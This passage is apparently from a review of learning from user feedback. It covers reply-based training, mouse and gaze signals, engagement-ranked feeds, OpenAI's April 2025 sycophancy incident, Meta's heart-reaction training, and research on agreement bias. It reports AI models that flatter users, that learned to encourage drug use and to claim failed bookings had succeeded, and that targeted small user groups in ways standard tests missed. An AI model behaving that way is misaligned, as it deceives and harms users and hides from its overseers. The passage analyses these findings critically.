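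This comparison favours feedback, because a model given the complaint can address it more easily. On real conversations, the automatic check for whether a complaint had been resolved also agreed poorly with human annotators, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.81 on a second set of responses, in which the researchers had planted errors. On that set, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. So there is good evidence that feedback helps a model repair the response it refers to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test whether training on feedback improves answers to other people's requests.

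Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on replies, but without rewriting any answers. Their method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of the original response if it had known what the user would say next. The training signal for a token is

log p(token | conversation, reply) − log p(token | conversation)

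Suppose a draft email starts with "Hey" and the user asks for a more formal tone. If seeing this request lowers the model's probability of "Hey" from 0.20 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from the reply, so there is less need for a detector to identify which replies are feedback.

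Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on 14,000 random conversations raised it only to 50.7, and lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding requests from 14.0 to 13.4. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the poor WildBench results came partly from how Liu and colleagues used the complaints.

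### Mouse movement and gaze

Users' gaze and mouse movements can give evidence of what they think of a response, even when they say nothing about it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both from 59 crowd workers, who asked chatbots 1,336 questions in multi-turn conversations. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. Software used their webcams to estimate where on the screen they were looking.

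In 695 cases, workers saw responses from two chatbots side by side and marked which they preferred. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the positions of the mouse and the gaze, and which character of the text each was on. They turned these records into features such as the time spent on each response and the furthest point reached in it, and added the lengths of the question and responses. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the preferred response from these features.

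They also used the predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' responses to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this training. The last column of the table gives the average gain, with a standard error of about 0.05. "Selected" means the 50 features that were most useful to the random forest.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy | Gain after DPO |
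|---|---|---|
| Language model, text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Language model, text and selected features | 59% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, all features | 61% | – |
| Random forest, selected features | 64% | 0.19 |
| Random forest, selected features without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, selected features without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' own answers | – | 0.11 |

The rise in accuracy from 55% to 64% means about 60 more correct predictions out of 695. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 features using all the comparisons, including the ones they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Some features also covered the time when workers were marking their preference, so the path of the mouse may have revealed part of the answer.

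The abstract's claim that the signals nearly tripled the improvement from DPO refers to the rise from 0.12 to 0.35, and the 0.35 came from the version without gaze. With the most accurate predictor, which used both mouse movement and gaze, the improvement was only 0.19, which is not clearly different from 0.12.

Oddly, the workers' own answers, which the random forest was trained to predict, produced a gain of only 0.11. Chang and colleagues think this is because their version of DPO could use the predictor's confidence, while a worker's answer recorded only which response they chose. If so, the gain from mouse data came partly from how the training used the labels and partly from the information in the mouse movements. Human raters also preferred the model trained with mouse and gaze data to the one trained on text predictions, but this check covered only 30 prompts and one model.

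The random forest also needed workers' stated preferences as training data, so a developer would still have to ask some users which response they prefer before interpreting everyone else's behaviour.

### Does attention show liking?

Chang and colleagues say that people spend longer on responses they like and tend to finish reading them. In their data, the further a worker read into a response, the more likely the model was to predict that the worker preferred it, though the effect levelled off.

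Reading time is harder to interpret. A reader may linger on a paragraph because she enjoys it, because it is badly written or because she doubts a claim. She may leave quickly because the first line answered her question. How closely the mouse follows gaze also depends on the length of the response. Workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll through a long response, so it followed their gaze closely, but with short responses the two were only weakly related. Workers also read the response on the left faster than the one on the right.

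Nobody asked the workers which passages they found difficult, so the study can't separate interest from confusion. Comparing two responses to the same question helps, because the subject is equally hard in both. But chatbots usually show one response at a time, and the researchers' model explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single responses. Workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and judge what they had read, which probably made them read more carefully than they would at home.

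For now, when a user pauses for a long time, it seems better for an assistant to ask a question than to record a preference. For example, it could ask whether a paragraph was unclear and use the answer to interpret the pause.

### Consent as a cost

Li and colleagues' formula for comparing methods includes the user's effort. Mouse tracking takes almost no effort, but the user gives up some privacy. She decides what to reveal each time she answers a question, whereas with tracking she may not know what she has revealed. A user might therefore prefer answering five questions to turning on her webcam, even though the questions take more effort.

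Chang and colleagues obtained the workers' consent and did not record video. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission. Kleine Buening and colleagues also call for consent when developers train on conversations. They note that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through their replies.

### What people think of inferences about them

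Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The inferences covered identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the researchers' tool added the one it identified as most sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, each linked to the messages it was based on.

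The 18 participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they judged 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

Participants objected to some inferences because they were wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had made a request once, and the tool described it as a habit. Other inferences were accurate but unwelcome. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants considered 166 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of these weren't useful for the system to know.

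Of the access factors the researchers measured, who would use the inference affected participants' comfort the most. Average comfort was 3.75 for ChatGPT's provider using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants were also more comfortable sharing inferences about their interests than about their relationships.

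They wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of sensitive ones and have temporary ones expire. Some also wanted to approve any sharing with other companies. A single switch that turns personalisation off would offer none of these choices, and someone who only wanted to correct a false inference would have to give up the useful ones as well.

Interviews with 18 people can reveal objections that a developer hadn't considered and the reasons behind them, but not how common each objection is. Even if the participants had been a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from about 52% to 94% of users. They were mostly young Americans who knew AI well, and people who agree to upload their chat history for a study are probably more relaxed about privacy than most. The 215 ratings came from the same 18 people, so they don't make the sample larger or more representative.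 The researchers' tool also made the inferences, and ChatGPT may make different ones.

The comfort ratings don't show that people would choose inference over questions, and the much larger PRISM-X survey points the other way.

### What the system saves and what it has to guess

Complaining about a bad response takes the user little extra time, since she would do it anyway to get a better one, but she has already had to read the bad one. Recording her mouse movements takes none of her time. Answering questions takes longer, but each answer refers to a known question, whereas a pause or a new message could have many causes.

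Users may also spend some of the time they save on checking the assistant's inferences. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference, but acknowledge that frequent reviews would be a burden. An assistant could reduce this burden by asking only about inferences that would change what it does. If one recipe request suggests that a user is vegan, for instance, the assistant could wait until she wants a restaurant booking and then ask whether she eats meat.

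## When what users reward differs from what they say they want

When a company trains a system to get more clicks, replies or thumbs-up ratings, any consistent gap between what users reward and what they say they want can affect everyone who uses the system, whereas a wrong guess about one user's diet spoils one restaurant booking. Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so some of the best evidence about this gap comes from their feeds.

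### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this kind of ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological baseline.

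Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, roughly 20 per participant, in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Without that last question, the study couldn't have shown whether the ranking worked against users. A feed might contain angrier tweets than the chronological one simply because the user likes the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow.

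The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The researchers preregistered these comparisons, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
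| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to stated preferences. This is too broad, because users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall. But a lead of 0.06 is very small, given that the algorithm had detailed records of each user's behaviour and the chronological feed only sorted tweets by time.

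The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study captured their feeds at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether the effect on their feelings about opponents lasted.

### Ranking by what users said

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed. Readers' feelings were almost bound to improve, because the same survey asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see it, and few people want to see tweets that upset them. The change in the tweets themselves is better evidence, since GPT-4's ratings of their content broadly agreed with the readers' ratings.

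A drawback of this feed is that it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. People who get the political tweets they ask for may therefore see fewer opposing views but just as much contempt for the people who hold them.

A small change to the ranking seemed to help. Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets must have had the same score. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. The pool had only about 20 tweets per person, around half of them chosen for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have accepted civil tweets from their opponents.

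### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement match people's stated preferences better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. The users answered questions about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model identified the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted.

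The researchers also measured the correlation between people's stated values and the values in posts that they engaged with.

| Engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and no chance of replying to it, but a 1% chance of liking post B and a 1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28, so the feed would rank post B higher even though the user is ten times less likely to like it.

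Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and then see more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and they have little data on replies. Their 961 labelled acts of engagement, from 149 people, would include only about 65 replies if 6.8% were replies. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, so not all behaviour is equally misleading.

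### More engagement with less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can spend more time on a feed that serves them worse. They compare this to eating crisps at a party. A guest may finish the bowl while hoping nobody refills it, but a host who judges by how much the guest ate will bring more.

Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. The considered self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay when the impulsive self isn't tempted. The model counts only the considered self's benefit:

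expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time. After each item, q is the probability that she still wants more, and p is the probability that the item tempts her impulsive self to continue. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wants. The second covers the items she reads only because she can't stop, and she forgoes W for each of them.

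Suppose our news reader has v = 2 and W = 1, so each article she wants leaves her better off by 1. The table shows what happens as the app changes its articles.

| Articles | q | p | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
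| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

More interesting articles and more tempting ones both lengthen her session from 10 items to about 14. But the interesting articles raise her benefit to 14, while the tempting ones reduce it to 6. A company that sees only the length of her session can't tell these cases apart. At a p of 0.92, she would expect opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The company sees engagement rise steadily until she suddenly leaves.

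Tempting articles can be good for her if they are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Her benefit then peaks at about 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and she reads about 12 items. But the company can keep lengthening her session until she reads about 29 items and gets no benefit.

In the model, the company wants to make users happy but misreads their behaviour, so all of this can happen even if the company isn't greedy. The argument also depends on treating the preferences users have on reflection as their real ones, and someone who enjoys an idle hour of scrolling might object to that.

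Measuring whether people come back only partly solves the problem. The user's considered self decides whether to return, so a return visit shows that she expects some benefit but not how much, since she would return for a benefit of 1 as well as for a benefit of 14.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

AI developers can face the same problem when they train chatbots on users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

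OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second account, published on 2 May, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

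An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid response scores 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5 on the main signal, but they score 0.4 and 0.8 in users' ratings.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on ratings | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The main signal still favours candour by the same amount, but training favours flattery once the ratings have more than a third of the weight.

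OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and neither account measures how much each change contributed. The ratings probably played a part, but the episode doesn't show that they would have caused the problem alone.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided that this outweighed the testers' doubts. That trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery in the moment, a flattering model will do well on those measures.

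OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and long-term satisfaction, and to let some users choose to try models early.

### Training on heart reactions

OpenAI published no figures on the effect of the ratings, but a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of a similar signal on real users. It used the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but weighted the predicted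 reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

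People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it several times in a row when the user had typed only gibberish or "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a question. Most of these questions were probably offers of further help rather than questions about the user's preferences, but rewarding a chatbot for ending conversations is likely to discourage both.

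Han and colleagues say that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. That score comes from another reward model, trained on the judgements of paid annotators. Some of the fall could therefore be because users and annotators want different things, but the needless goodbyes are harder to defend.

The researchers had chosen hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. This is a sensible check, but happier users may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. People may also keep returning to a chatbot that serves them less well than it could, as in the model of the two selves.

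### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Earlier experiments tested a much worse case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They designed some of these users to reward harmful answers. For example, some wanted encouragement to take drugs, and others who were trying to book a trip gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed.

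The model learned to encourage the drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it did this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. It learned to recognise these users from background details and behaved normally with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to notice. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has about a 55% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In the 2% case, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

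The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

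These results show what training can do if a few users reward harmful answers and reveal who they are, but not how many real users would do this. The models were also small ones from 2024. In an experiment with real users, Han and colleagues found the much milder faults of excessive cheerfulness and needless goodbyes. However, they looked at overall rates and a selection of responses, so they could easily have missed behaviour aimed at a small group.

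### Do people prefer agreement?

If people generally preferred answers that agreed with them, training on almost any human feedback would encourage flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between chatbot responses. They used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

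In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

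The overall preference for agreement was weak, and some of it was justified, because a chatbot should agree with a correct claim. But when a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters still preferred the more agreeable response by a large margin. They are ordinary users voting for the response they like, so their votes are the closest of the three collections to thumbs-up ratings. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. The collections contain different conversations, so this difference can't be attributed entirely to who was choosing.

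A developer can keep using human feedback and still reduce the pressure towards flattery by checking which claims people reward a model for agreeing with, then rebalancing the data. Rewarding agreement carries some risk even when users are right, because a model trained on many correct claims may learn that agreeing with users is good in general.

### The case for behavioural data

Statements are still not a safe replacement for behaviour. People may not know how much politics they read, and in a survey they may give the answer that sounds better. A Twitter user who enjoys arguments might tell researchers that she would rather not see them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists often trust choices more than statements for reasons like these. In the lottery experiment, past choices predicted later ones better than written instructions did.

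Platforms can record some behaviour on every visit, but they get far fewer survey answers or clicks on a "show less" button, and the people who do respond may not be typical.

Many platforms combine the two by asking some users how they feel about particular posts, training a model to predict the answers, and ranking posts by both these predictions and engagement. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using such surveys can make users more likely to stay. Platforms can also improve feeds without losing much engagement. In another experiment that Milli and colleagues cite, showing people fewer hostile tweets did not reduce how often they liked or shared posts.

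Users can also try to steer a system themselves, with mixed results. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even when they had controls for this. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions and promised to let users choose between personalities.

Giving an assistant more information about a user, however, can make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user, while long analytical texts slightly lowered it. The people in these tests were invented, and a language model judged the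 responses. Even so, a developer who adds user profiles to an assistant should test whether it still tells those users when they are wrong.
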